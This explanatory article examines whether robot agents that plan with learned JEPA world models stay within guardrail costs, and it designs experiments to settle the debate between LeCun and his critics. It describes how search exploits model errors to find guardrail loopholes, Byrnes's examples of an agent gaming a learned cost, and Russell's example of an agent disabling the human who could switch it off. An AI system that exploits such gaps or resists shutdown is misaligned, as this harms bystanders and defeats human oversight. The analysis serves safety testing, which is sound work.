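# Testing whether AI agents that plan with learned world models stay within their guardrails

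## How a world-model planner chooses actions and where a guardrail enters

A world model is a learned model that predicts the result of an action in a given situation. An agent with one can choose its actions by search. It proposes many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, scores the predictions and carries out the sequence with the best score. Control engineers have used this method, called model predictive control, since the 1970s, mostly with handwritten equations. Newer agents learn their models from video instead, and nobody has written down what those models contain.

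Because the agent chooses actions that minimise its cost function, a designer can try to make it safe by adding terms that give dangerous outcomes a high cost. A guardrail is a limit that the agent must respect whatever its task, for example "keep the gripper away from the person's hand". Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who also worked at Meta for many years, argues that such guardrails can make these agents safe. Critics expect a strong planner to find plans that formally satisfy the guardrail but violate it in practice. The dispute depends heavily on how these planners work, and V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot-control system that Meta published in June 2025, illustrates most of the mechanism.

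### The encoder and the predictor

V-JEPA 2-AC is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that LeCun proposed in 2022. An encoder turns an image or video into a list of numbers, called an embedding or latent, and the model learns to predict the embeddings of missing or future input rather than its pixels. A model that predicted pixels would have to predict details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. The main attraction of a JEPA is that its embeddings can leave out such unpredictable details, but this also means that training determines which facts about a scene they keep.

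In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built the system in two stages. They first trained an encoder of up to one billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. They hid patches of each clip and trained the network to predict the embeddings of the hidden patches from the visible ones. This kind of training can collapse, meaning that the encoder turns every input into the same numbers, which makes prediction trivial. To prevent this, the team computed the targets with a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder.

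That stage involves no actions. In the second stage, the team froze the encoder and trained a predictor on top of it, a new network with about 300 million parameters. The data came from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. After dropping clips shorter than four seconds, the team had under 62 hours of video. They used the images and the recorded state of the gripper but left out rewards, task descriptions and success labels, so the training set included failed attempts as well as successful ones.

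An action in this system is seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position (three numbers), orientation (three) and opening (one) from one frame to the next. Frames in the training clips are a quarter of a second apart. The predictor takes the current embedding, the gripper's state and an action, and outputs the embedding of the next frame. Feeding that output back in with another action gives the embedding of the frame after that, and the user can repeat this for as many steps as they want. The embedding of a single frame is a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, or roughly 360,000 numbers, none of which has a label such as "cup" or "hand".

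### One decision, step by step

The user specifies the task with a photograph of the desired result, such as the gripper closed around a cup. The planner, the search procedure that proposes and scores action sequences, then works as follows.

1. The encoder turns the current camera image into an embedding $z_k$ and the goal photograph into an embedding $z_g$.
2. The planner draws 800 candidate action sequences at random from a bell curve centred on "do nothing".
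3. The predictor rolls each candidate forward and outputs the embedding that should result.
4. The planner scores each candidate by the distance between the predicted embedding and the goal embedding.
5. It keeps the 10 cheapest candidates, moves and narrows the bell curve to fit them, and draws 800 more. It does this for ten rounds.
6. The robot executes the first action of the final average plan. The camera takes a new picture, and everything starts again from step 1.

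Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method (CEM), the usual planner for these models. The search budget is the number of candidates CEM scores before acting, which here is 800 times 10, or 8,000, for each movement of the arm.

The score in step 4 is the task cost. For a plan of $T$ actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$, with $\hat z_T$ the embedding that the model predicts after the last of them,

$$C_{\text{task}}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert_1 ,$$

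where the double bars mean: take the difference between the two embeddings number by number, drop the signs and add up. The formula has one peculiarity that matters later. It looks at the final predicted state and ignores how the plan gets there.

In the reported robot experiments, Assran and colleagues set $T$ to 1, so the planner planned one action ahead. They found this enough because their tasks are "relatively greedy", meaning that moving closer to the goal picture at every step usually completes the task. Each action took 16 seconds to compute on one consumer graphics card, or nearly five minutes for a full pick-and-place run of 18 steps. With Cosmos, a world model that generates video, the same planner needed four minutes per action, although it drew only a tenth as many samples.

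The team tested V-JEPA 2-AC on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arm reached a target position every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and moved to a target while holding either object in 75%. It completed pick-and-place in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box, compared with 15% and 10% for Octo, a robot policy trained by imitation. To help V-JEPA 2-AC with pick-and-place, people supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the grasped object and one of the object near its destination, and the system switched from one to the next on a fixed schedule.

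These results depend heavily on replanning. In one example, the action the model scored as best moved the arm about half as far as the action that actually connected the start image to the goal image. The arm still got there because a step that fell short left less distance for the next one to cover, and in the reaching tests it ended within 4 cm of the target. Replanning cannot undo a guardrail violation, such as the gripper striking the hand, so a model accurate enough for the task may not be accurate enough to keep the arm within its limits.

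### Adding the guardrail cost

LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT, divided what the planner minimises into a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and guardrail objectives, which the slides define as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at Harvard under the same title, kept the diagram. Both sets of slides apply the guardrail costs to the entire sequence of predicted states, while the task cost sits at the end. The slides give the idea as boxes and arrows. As a formula it reads

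$$C(a_{1:T}) = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert_1 \;+\; \sum_{i}\lambda_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_i(\hat z_t) .$$

Each $G_i$ is a guardrail cost function that is near zero for harmless predicted states and high for states that break limit $i$. The weight $\lambda_i$, which the slides leave out, sets how much a violation counts relative to progress on the task. The inner sum runs over every predicted state, so a plan that moves the gripper through a forbidden zone is penalized even if the gripper ends up somewhere allowed.

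Seen from V-JEPA 2-AC, the proposal is partly built.

| Part of LeCun's design | In V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|
| Encoder | Yes, trained on video and then frozen |
| World model that takes actions as input | Yes, the 300-million-parameter predictor |
| Task cost | Yes, distance to a goal image |
| Search, then replanning after the first action | Yes, with CEM |
| Guardrail cost | No |
| Cost on states along the way | No, only on the last predicted state |
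| Several possible futures for one plan | No, one prediction per action sequence |
| Planning at several levels of detail | No, people supply the intermediate goals |

Assran and colleagues implemented no guardrail term; their planner minimises only the task cost. They did cap the size of each action, which keeps the gripper from moving more than about 13 cm at a time. The cap may protect bystanders as a side effect, but the reason they give for it is that large actions are rare in the training data, which makes the model's predictions for them less trustworthy.

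So the success rates above are evidence that the planning loop works on real robots, but they provide no evidence for or against guardrails. The 2023 slides contain no guardrail experiment either. They list open problems, including learning the cost functions and planning with inaccurate world models.

Adding a guardrail cost to V-JEPA 2-AC as it stands would also do less than the formula suggests, because with $T = 1$ the sum covers only one predicted state. The planner would detect a collision one action ahead, but it could not detect that it was moving into a state from which every next action breaks the limit. A longer horizon would fix that, but prediction errors accumulate from step to step, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon.

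The input $G_i$ needs depends on what it limits. A limit on the gripper's own position needs no world model, because the actions are changes in position and adding them up gives the planned path. A limit that concerns a hand, a glass or a spilled liquid has to be computed from the embedding's 360,000 unlabelled numbers, and somebody must train a further network to read them. LeCun's guardrails are immutable in the sense that the agent cannot rewrite them, but the encoder and predictor can still give them inaccurate inputs.

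### Three related models

Most of the tests so far use smaller relatives of V-JEPA 2-AC, because these run in simulators and train cheaply.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trained a predictor on top of DINOv2, a frozen image encoder from Meta, and used CEM to find actions that minimize the squared distance to a goal image. In simulation, it succeeded in at least 90% of trials on two navigation tasks, an arm-reaching task and Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. It also handled rope and loose particles.

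In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the name **JEPA-WM** for all models that learn their dynamics only by predicting embeddings, without rewards or image reconstruction. They compared encoders, predictors, training recipes and planners one at a time, then combined the best choices into a model that outperforms DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC.

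*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder and a predictor together from raw pixels. The two have 15 million parameters combined and train in a few hours on a single graphics card. The model represents each image with 192 numbers, so it plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM and finishes a full plan in under a second. This speed makes it the natural choice for experiments that need thousands of runs.

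All three use essentially the same task cost as V-JEPA 2-AC, which is the distance between the last predicted state and the goal. Terver and colleagues point out that the cost could equally use all the intermediate predictions, as a guardrail cost must. This would require little change to the code.

### Four places where a guardrail can fail

The planner uses the predicted cost, which is computed on the model's prediction. But a bystander is affected by the true cost, which is the same cost computed on what happens when the robot executes the plan. A guardrail fails when the predicted cost is low but the robot breaks the limit anyway, or when the cost was never a good measure of the limit. These failures can start in four places in the system.

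**The encoder drops the relevant fact.** No cost function can penalise something that is missing from the embedding. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) gives an example from an environment with two balls, one of which the agent controls. Encoders trained in the style of LeWorldModel passed the usual check, which is for collapse, but their embeddings represented the other ball instead of the controlled one, and planning failed. Adding a small output head that ties the embedding to physical quantities restored the missing information. The same head can turn a physical rule into a planning cost, which is close to what a guardrail designer wants.

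Different models' embeddings lose different information. Maes and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read physical quantities off the embedding in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. With LeWorldModel's embeddings, the probes' readings correlated with the true values at 0.998 for the gripper's position, 0.21 for its rotation and 0.39 for the speed of the arm's joints. With DINO-WM's embeddings, the correlations were 0.92 for rotation and 0.85 for joint speed. LeWorldModel's embeddings therefore provide good information for enforcing a no-go zone for the gripper but very little for enforcing a speed limit.

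**The predictor can be wrong even when the estimate of the present state is right.** Assran and colleagues decoded some of their model's predictions back into images and found that the cup was slightly lower than in the real recording by the last frame. The model also has to infer from the picture which way "left" and "forward" point, and its error grew almost linearly with the camera's angle around the table. For their experiments, they tried camera positions by hand until one worked well. The actions the model inferred were off by about 1.6 cm on average, for movements of about 5 cm. An error of that size would exceed a safety margin of one centimetre.

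A deterministic predictor also gives only one future per plan, so it cannot represent both possibilities when a person might or might not reach across the table. LeCun's slides propose handling this with extra variables that represent the different possible outcomes, and they mention planning for the worst case, but V-JEPA 2-AC does neither.

**The cost function can score the wrong state.** A planner can then choose poor actions even if its predictions are perfect. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied LeWorldModel-style planners that plan several steps ahead, execute only the first few and then replan. The usual task cost scores the state at the end of the plan, which the agent never reaches because it replans first. Scoring the last state the agent would reach before replanning fixed two of the standard tasks, and adding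 costs for the states along the way fixed much of the wider set. Some failures that looked like world-model errors therefore came from which states the cost function scored.

Guardrail costs can go wrong in the same way. LeWorldModel predicts only every fifth moment of simulated time and, in its standard setting, five predicted steps are carried out before a new observation. A guardrail cost summed over all the predicted states would check 5 moments out of 25, so the gripper could clip an obstacle between two of them without adding to the cost. The weights can also cause violations. If breaking the limit adds 3 units of guardrail cost and saves 5 units of task cost, the planner will break it even when every part of the system works as designed. Hard constraints and shields exist largely to prevent such trades, because they reject a plan that breaks the limit instead of adding a penalty to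 it.

**The search finds the errors.** This is the failure that critics have in mind, and it differs from the rest because it gets worse with effort. Write the predicted cost of a plan as its true cost plus an error:

$$\hat C(a) = C(a) + e(a) .$$

The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost $\hat C$. A plan can have a low $\hat C$ because its true cost $C$ is low or because the model's error $e$ is strongly negative. The more plans the planner compares, the more negative the lowest error tends to be. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve centered on zero, the lowest error would average about 2.5 standard deviations below zero among 100 plans and about 3.8 among 8,000, the number V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates. A model that is right about nearly every plan can therefore be wrong about the one the planner chooses. Selecting plans whose cost the model wrongly predicts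 to be low is called model exploitation.

In practice, the model's errors are not independent. Similar plans tend to share an error, so CEM can settle on a whole region where the model is too optimistic and spend its later rounds searching there. But CEM executes an average of its best candidates, which should average out errors that affect only one isolated plan. Zhou and colleagues found that CEM beat gradient descent, a method that follows the slope of the cost, on the same model and the same cost. This result is consistent with model errors misleading gradient descent, but gradient descent can also get stuck in shallow dips of the cost even when the model is accurate.

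LeCun, who made the proposal, lists this problem as open, describing it as "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space". The 13 cm cap in V-JEPA 2-AC is a crude remedy that keeps the search near actions in the model's training data. Experiments would need to measure how well such a remedy holds when the search budget grows from 8,000 candidates to millions.

*VIScore*, a diagnostic tool for latent world models, splits planning success along similar lines, into encoder, predictor, planner and task tolerance. Its scores correlate at 0.90 with actual success rates, and computing them takes about seven seconds per model because the planner isn't run. Skipping the planner is unlikely to be enough for testing a guardrail, since violations that appear only under heavy search will not show up until somebody runs the search, executes the winning plan and compares the predicted cost with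 the true one.

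## Stating the disagreement so that a test can decide it

LeCun and his critics largely agree on how such a planner works. Both expect it to carry out the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and they know that predictions can be wrong. They disagree about whether a guardrail still works when the planner's search becomes strong, and each side can explain away a result that counts against it. A supporter can blame a badly chosen guardrail if the robot hits the hand, and a critic can say the planner was too weak to find a way past the guardrail if it never does. To rule out both replies in advance, a useful test needs a prediction from each position that could turn out false.

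### LeCun: guardrails bind by construction

In February 2026 LeCun replied to Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who wants advanced AI to predict rather than pursue goals. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces the reply. LeCun agreed that large language models are unsafe, but he said this was because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wants AI systems that "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", with safety guardrails among those goals. In *World Models* (2026), a lecture at Brown University, he presented the same architecture as the long-term plan of AMI Labs, the startup he now chairs. A system with this architecture uses search to produce its actions, "subject to safety guardrails".

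The argument is strong because a language model can write a harmful sentence without any part of the system having compared it with a limit, whereas a planner of LeCun's type checks every plan against the guardrail before acting. A hard constraint would also stop the planner from trading a violation for progress on the task. But this design guarantees only that the outcome the model predicts stays within the limit, and the actual outcome may differ.

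LeCun doesn't expect designers to get the guardrails right on the first attempt. In his Harvard slides, he proposes to solve alignment through "trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems" and likens the design of objectives to lawmaking. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk to that of aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation keep low. To test this position, designers can find violations in a sandbox, repair the guardrail or the model, and try again. If LeCun is right, the violation rate in new scenes should be below an agreed threshold after an agreed number of repairs, and stay there when the search budget grows.

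### Byrnes: the planner looks for the gaps

The most detailed criticism is a post on the forum LessWrong, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). It examines the 2022 paper in which LeCun first set out the architecture. That paper puts the agent's basic drives in an "intrinsic cost" module that neither learning nor outsiders can change. Byrnes objects that the paper never specifies the function inside the module, and that nobody knows how to write one that would make a highly capable agent controllable or kind.

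Byrnes makes the objection concrete by filling in how the cost could be built. People label video frames for signs of human joy, praise and pain, a network learns to predict their labels, and the designers freeze it into the cost. An agent with this cost could strap people into beds and keep them on heroin drips because they would thank it endlessly, in which case the cost measures the wrong thing. It could also edit films of happy people until some odd texture pushed the network's score to an extreme value, because the network misjudges an input unlike anything in its training data. Search makes both problems worse because a planner selects the situations in which the cost is abnormally low.

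Byrnes adds that a reproducible example of the failure would not make it easy to patch, because machine learning has no general defence against inputs chosen to fool a network. This contradicts LeCun's case for trial and error. If Byrnes is right, then after designers patch a violation and run the search again, the planner should find a different violation about as often as before.

If the model's errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the damage would grow slowly with search. Going from 8,000 candidate plans to a million would move the lowest error from about 3.8 standard deviations below zero to about 4.9. A designer could offset that by making the typical error 22% smaller, which is an ordinary improvement for a learned model. The critics' case therefore depends on regions that random plans rarely reach and where the model or the guardrail cost is very wrong. On a plot of violation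 rate against search budget, such regions would show up as a jump instead of a slow climb.

Byrnes's examples concern human goods that are hard to define and an agent that can buy drugs. A rule like "keep the gripper ten centimetres from the hand" is much easier to write down, so an agent that obeyed it would not refute his argument about "do not harm people". A fair test therefore needs at least one limit whose violation only a trained network can recognise, such as a rule against spilling liquid on someone.

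### Bengio: keep the model and remove the goal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. It consists of a world model that generates theories about the data and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. Removing the search loop from V-JEPA 2-AC would leave a predictor that roughly resembles this design. An operator could use it to predict the effects of a movement, but it would never choose one. The proposed Scientist AI would also consider many theories and report its uncertainty.

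In the paper, Bengio and colleagues discuss an agent very close to LeCun's design, with a primary goal and an added safety goal. They concede that a perfectly specified safety goal would keep the danger small, but they expect real safety goals to be imperfect and to conflict with the primary goal, so that the agent benefits from exploiting loopholes. They base this on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Optimising an approximate objective improves the true one at first, but past some point the true objective gets worse while the approximate one keeps improving. A stronger planner gets further past that point.

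They expect the opposite trend for the Scientist AI. Its training objective has one best solution, the correct probability, and more computing power brings the network closer to it. They would also use the Scientist AI to check other agents, blocking an action if the estimated probability of harm is too high under any plausible reading of the safety rule.

An experiment could therefore vary the computation given to the planner and to a separate checker independently. On this view, more computation for the planner should raise the violation rate, and more for the checker should lower it. The second prediction is less certain, because if the planner has access to the checker's verdicts while it searches, it will search for plans that pass, and the checker becomes one more approximate objective. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that loopholes could return when someone asks their system for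 plans that are hard to reconcile with the safety rule. The experiment should run once with the verdicts available to the planner and again with them hidden.

### The guaranteed-safe authors: no plan without a proof

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues want a verifier to show that the system meets a written safety specification relative to a world model, either by a proof or by a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation. A low measured rate of violations would not be enough. They rank world models from 0 to 5. A trained black-box simulator, the nearest match to a JEPA predictor, is at level 1, while level 3 requires experts to audit every part of a causal model. Nobody can audit V-JEPA 2-AC's embeddings that way, so its planner would fall well short of their standard even if it committed no violations in testing.

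The framework still gives a number to test. Suppose a plan provably respects the limit inside the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. Over $n$ steps, the plan then respects the limit in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 98.2% over the 18 steps of a pick-and-place run and 36.8% over 1,000 steps. LeCun's Harvard slides use the same expression to argue that language models almost always fail on long answers, because each word has a small chance of leaving the set of correct answers.

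Verified plans should therefore break the limit in at most a fraction $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of episodes. If they break it more often, the estimate of $\varepsilon$ was too low. This could easily happen with a learned model, because its error rate may be far higher on the plans that a search selects than on the ordinary plans used to measure it.

### What each result would force people to revise

These predictions follow from the published arguments, though the people who made those arguments might word the predictions differently. The table assumes that only one quantity changes at a time and everything else, including the guardrail and the tasks, stays fixed.

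| Violation rate against | If it stays flat or falls | If it rises | A result that would settle nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search budget | The critics give up the claim that more planning widens small gaps, at least for limits of this kind | LeCun gives up "by construction" or makes a cap on search part of the design | A flat line over budgets where the predicted cost has also stopped falling |
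| Model size | Bengio revises the claim that an agent's risk grows with its capability | LeCun stops counting on better world models to close the gap | Any result from a single size |
| Task horizon, counted per step | The guaranteed-safe authors have less reason to distrust tests of long tasks | LeCun limits the length of tasks or adds a separate safeguard for long ones | A rise per episode that longer exposure explains |

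Violations have to be counted per step because longer episodes give the agent more chances to fail. With a constant 0.1% chance of a violation at each step, 1.8% of 18-step episodes and 63% of 1,000-step episodes would contain at least one, and that increase would not settle the disagreement. A per-step rate that rises with the horizon, however, would mean that prediction errors accumulate or that longer plans give the search more room to find gaps.

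A test of Byrnes's claim about patches needs to separately measure the violation rate after each round of repair. This measurement is valid only if the planner searches for plans again each time, because a repaired guardrail will reject the plans its designers used to repair it.

Some demonstrations would persuade nobody, even with a clean result. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* includes an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. An agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off with some small probability $p$, and the agent can press a button that disables the human. Pressing the button raises the chance of coffee from $1-p$ to 1, so the best plan includes pressing it for any $p$ above zero. Russell calls this "a simple mathematical observation", so a trained planner that pressed the button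 would add little evidence. LeCun's design can prevent this just as simply, by penalizing the button press by more than $p$ times the value of the coffee. The real disagreement is about actions of this kind that the designer didn't anticipate.

The lack of a safety proof won't settle the disagreement between LeCun and Byrnes either. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, grants that the architecture is not provably safe and points out that the same is true of nearly every rival approach, including training on human feedback. A test should therefore include a comparison, such as the same agent without its guardrail or a policy trained by imitation on the same tasks.

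### Fixing the thresholds before the run

Before the final test, each side should commit to the details it could otherwise use to excuse an unfavorable result. LeCun's supporters should write the guardrail and freeze it, so that they cannot later call it badly chosen. The critics should name the search budget and model size at which they expect it to fail. Both sides should agree on the highest acceptable violation rate and on what counts as a violation in the ground truth, which is the simulator's record of what happened. They should also set a minimum rate of task success, because an agent can avoid hitting people by never moving.

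The acceptable rate depends on the use. A robot that performs 100 episodes a day would break its limit about once a day at a rate of 1%, and about once in 100 days at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues cite the aviation standard of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Even a test without a single violation leaves room for a rate above zero. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that the clean run leaves plausible:

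$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a test finds no violations in n trials, the upper 95% bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) found no violations in 288 trials of automated parking, so the bound is about 1.04% per episode. If the true rate were 1 in 200, nearly a quarter of such studies would still find no violations. The reported success rates imply 96 trials for each of three tasks, so the bound for any single task is about 3.1%.

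To show a violation rate below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a violation. With V-JEPA 2-AC, at 16 seconds per action and 18 actions per episode, those trials would take 100 days on one graphics card. A search budget a hundred times larger would increase that to 27 years. LeWorldModel finishes a plan in under a second at its usual budget, so the trials would take three and a half days with ten plans per episode.

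The team must also decide beforehand what to do if a violation occurs. With one violation, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and supporting the same claim then takes about 47,000 trials. The team may restart the count after each repair, but only if it reports the failed rounds. Otherwise it could repeat the test until it got a run without violations by luck.

Showing that a violation rate rises often takes fewer episodes than showing that it is very low. Roughly 300 episodes per search budget give an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1% to 5% between two budgets, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an increase from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 per budget. Laboratories with modest computers can therefore test the critics' main prediction long before anyone can certify a guardrail for use around people.

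All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Three hundred runs of one scene with the cup moved by a centimetre carry much less information than 300 different scenes. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing intervention. The rule of three allows for up to three failures per million miles, which is more cautious than concluding from this record that the car probably fails less than once per million. Either figure could become useless if human drivers began to behave more aggressively around such cars.

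LeCun's comparison is to aviation, whose safety standard is too high to verify by trials alone. Showing a rate of one failure per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flight. Engineers can reach such figures by combining parts. As Dalrymple and colleagues calculate, if two redundant components each fail once in $n$ uses, and fail independently, both fail together once in $n^2$ uses. A guardrail cost and a shield that each fail once in 100 episodes would then fail together once in 10,000, and a few hundred trials of each would support the individual figures. But the two may not fail independently. If both use the same embedding, an encoder that misses the hand will make both fail, and a planner that searches for plans acceptable to both will tend to find the cases where they fail together.

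### From small models to strong ones

Even if a 15-million-parameter model passes every test, a more capable model might fail. Bengio and colleagues compare some current safety methods to a cage that holds a bear cub but may not hold the adult. The comparison is an argument, not a measurement, but it is easy to see why a less capable system might pass. A small model may not represent the facts that an exploit depends on, such as the position of the camera used for a safety check. A robot arm with seven numbers per action also has few ways to get around a rule. Byrnes expects the worst gaps to appear once an agent can do things without precedent in its training, such as inventing new technology.

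Failures on small models don't reliably carry over to larger ones either. If a weak model violates a guardrail, LeCun could fairly blame the model's inaccuracy and expect a more accurate one to avoid the violation. Both objections are reasonable, so a result from a single model size is nearly useless for settling the larger dispute.

The team could partly test whether success on small models carries over to larger ones by training four models that differ only in size, with the same data, guardrail and tasks. Comparing LeWorldModel with V-JEPA 2-AC wouldn't isolate the effect of size, because they differ in almost everything else too. Before testing the largest model, the team would publish a forecast for it based on the other three. Suppose the violation rates were 2%, 1% and 0.5% at 15, 60 and 240 million parameters. The trend would predict 0.25% at 960 million, or between 3 and 13 violations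 in 3,000 episodes, and the range would be somewhat wider after allowing for error in the fitted trend. Thirty violations would show that success on the smaller models had been misleading.

In a second series, the search budget should grow with the model, because a stronger agent will probably have both a better model and more computing power for planning. If violations fall with model size at a fixed budget but rise when both grow together, then better models help, as LeCun argues, but stronger planners can cancel the gain, as the critics argue. Even a steady decline in both series would justify extrapolating only slightly beyond the largest model tested, because a larger model might have an ability that none of the tested models had.

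## Choosing a simulator that records what really happened

All of these tests count violations, and the count has to come from ground truth rather than from the agent's own embedding. If the agent's encoder misses a hand, the guardrail cost stays low, and a violation counter that reads the same embedding misses any violation involving that hand. A simulator can supply the ground truth because it computes every position and contact itself.

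*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) gives an idea of how often a model's own reading can be wrong. A JEPA planner controlled a real robot arm, which stopped when the model's score indicated that the task was finished. A judge agreed that it was finished in 87 of 100 runs with a goal image and 92 of 100 with a typed instruction. The disagreements were about task completion, not safety, but a method of counting violations that was wrong in 8% to 13% of runs would be too inaccurate to measure a violation rate of 1%.

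The ground truth must also stay hidden from the agent, or the test no longer covers perception. Testers can easily leak it by accident. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform for training and testing world models that keeps all simulator output in one dictionary and passes the whole dictionary to the program that chooses the actions. A tester should pass on only the camera images, the goal and the readings that a real robot's sensors would provide.

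### What the simulator has to do

To compare a plan's predicted cost with its true cost, the tester must execute the plan from the exact state in which the planner made it. Many simulators restore that state only approximately. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that restoring a saved state in Push-T runs one step of physics, which shifts the pusher by about one unit on a canvas 512 units wide. This shift hardly matters for a task that allows an error of 20 units, but it could decide whether the pusher touches the edge of a forbidden zone.

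The simulator should also be able to execute plans that the agent rejected. On 64 Push-T tasks, Jia and colleagues saved 900 of the 9,000 candidates that CEM scored for each plan and ran them all from the same starting state. With two versions of CEM, this came to 115,200 runs and took about eight minutes without a graphics card. In a guardrail test, such runs would reveal safe plans that the guardrail wrongly penalises. They would also reveal unsafe plans that it rates as safe and that the planner rejected only because another plan scored slightly better. A larger search might choose one of these unsafe plans.

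Measuring the world model's prediction error can't replace running the plans. In *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same platform, the prediction errors of successful and failed Push-T plans largely overlapped.

Violation labels are most useful if they include when the violation happened and how bad it was, for example how hard the gripper pressed. The simulator has to check for violations at every physics step, because checking only once per planning step would miss brief contacts.

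Each task also needs a known solution. Jia and colleagues cut a 30-step window out of a recorded demonstration, replayed its actions and used the final frame as the goal, so they knew that at least one plan reached it. In a guardrail test, the known solution must also stay within the limit. Otherwise, an agent that stops short of the goal may have had no safe way to reach it. But if the easiest route is also safe, the task doesn't test the guardrail. The most informative tasks would have both a short known solution that breaks the limit and a longer one that doesn't.

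Finally, the tester should be able to change the horizon separately from the scene's appearance. The stable-worldmodel platform lets users vary colours, shapes, lighting and physical properties such as mass and friction, and it holds each setting constant for a whole episode. Changing only the colour of the Push-T canvas cut LeWorldModel's success rate from 50.8% to 6.0%, so a clean safety record against one background is weak evidence of safety against another.

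### Which environments have what

Researchers have released trained JEPA models for most of the usual test environments. Meta AI's *JEPA-WMs Pretrained Models* covers Push-T, Wall, PointMaze and Metaworld, and includes a model trained on Droid for use in RoboCasa, a photorealistic kitchen simulator. The *VIScore* release adds several hundred small models for Push-T, Two-Room and a few other tasks. These environments measure task success but do not label safety violations.

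Other simulators do label safety violations. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning in which simple robots move past hazards. According to *AutoCost* (2023), the robot in its predecessor, Safety Gym, is penalized for hitting fixed pillars or entering marked danger areas, which do not physically stop it. SafeLIBERO provides robot-arm tasks with collision labels. *SafeDojo* (2026) used 1,500 recordings for each of its task suites, half with collisions, but the world model it trained was a video generator, not a JEPA.

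| Environment | What the agent does | Released JEPA model | Violation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Pushes a T-shaped block on a flat surface | Yes | No |
| Wall, PointMaze, Two-Room | Moves a point through doors or a maze | Yes | No |
| Metaworld | Uses a simulated arm to reach, push or open things | Yes | No |
| RoboCasa | Uses an arm in a photorealistic kitchen | Yes, trained on real-robot video | No |
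| Safety-Gymnasium | Drives a simple robot past hazards | No | Yes |
| SafeLIBERO | Uses an arm without hitting obstacles | No | Yes |
| VParkBench | Parks a car or a tractor with a trailer | Trained, not yet public | Yes, not yet public |

None of these environments publicly offers both. VParkBench comes closest, but Toyota and its university partners have not yet released the data and code, pending a legal review.

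A small team could fill the gap by adding labels where models already exist or by training a JEPA where labels already exist. For the first option, the platform's built-in environments, such as Push-T, report their full state, and users can attach a short program that adds its own data to the output. Marking a forbidden zone in Push-T and logging every entry into it would be a small job. For the second, Safety-Gymnasium already has labels and can supply camera images, which *SafeDreamer* (2023) used to train a different type of world model on five of the benchmark's tasks. The missing JEPA is not much of an obstacle, because LeWorldModel takes little compute to train. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) also planned with a learned model in Safety-Gymnasium, but the model's input was 53 sensor channels instead of images, so its results cannot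 show whether an encoder would capture a hazard from images.

The flat environments are good for measuring how well a guardrail works under heavy search, since runs take very little compute and a tester can inspect every failure. They cannot show whether the agent would recognise a hand on a cluttered table. They may also be too easy for tests of model size. Terver and colleagues found that larger encoders and deeper predictors did not improve planning in simple simulators but did on Droid. If a team tested four model sizes on Push-T alone, an unchanged violation rate might only mean that the smallest model had already learned everything the task could teach.

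Their Droid test compares the planner's actions with those in 16 videos of a real arm. Nobody executes the planned actions, so no violation can occur.

### VParkBench, a testbed built for guardrails

Kim and colleagues created VParkBench to test JEPA-Shield. The agent sees a parking area from above and must steer a vehicle into a given space. One setting has a car and 16 spaces, and another has a tractor-trailer and 40 bays arranged in pairs. For a third setting, which covers only the car, the team reconstructed a real 12-space lot from video as a photorealistic 3D scene and inserted simulated vehicles.

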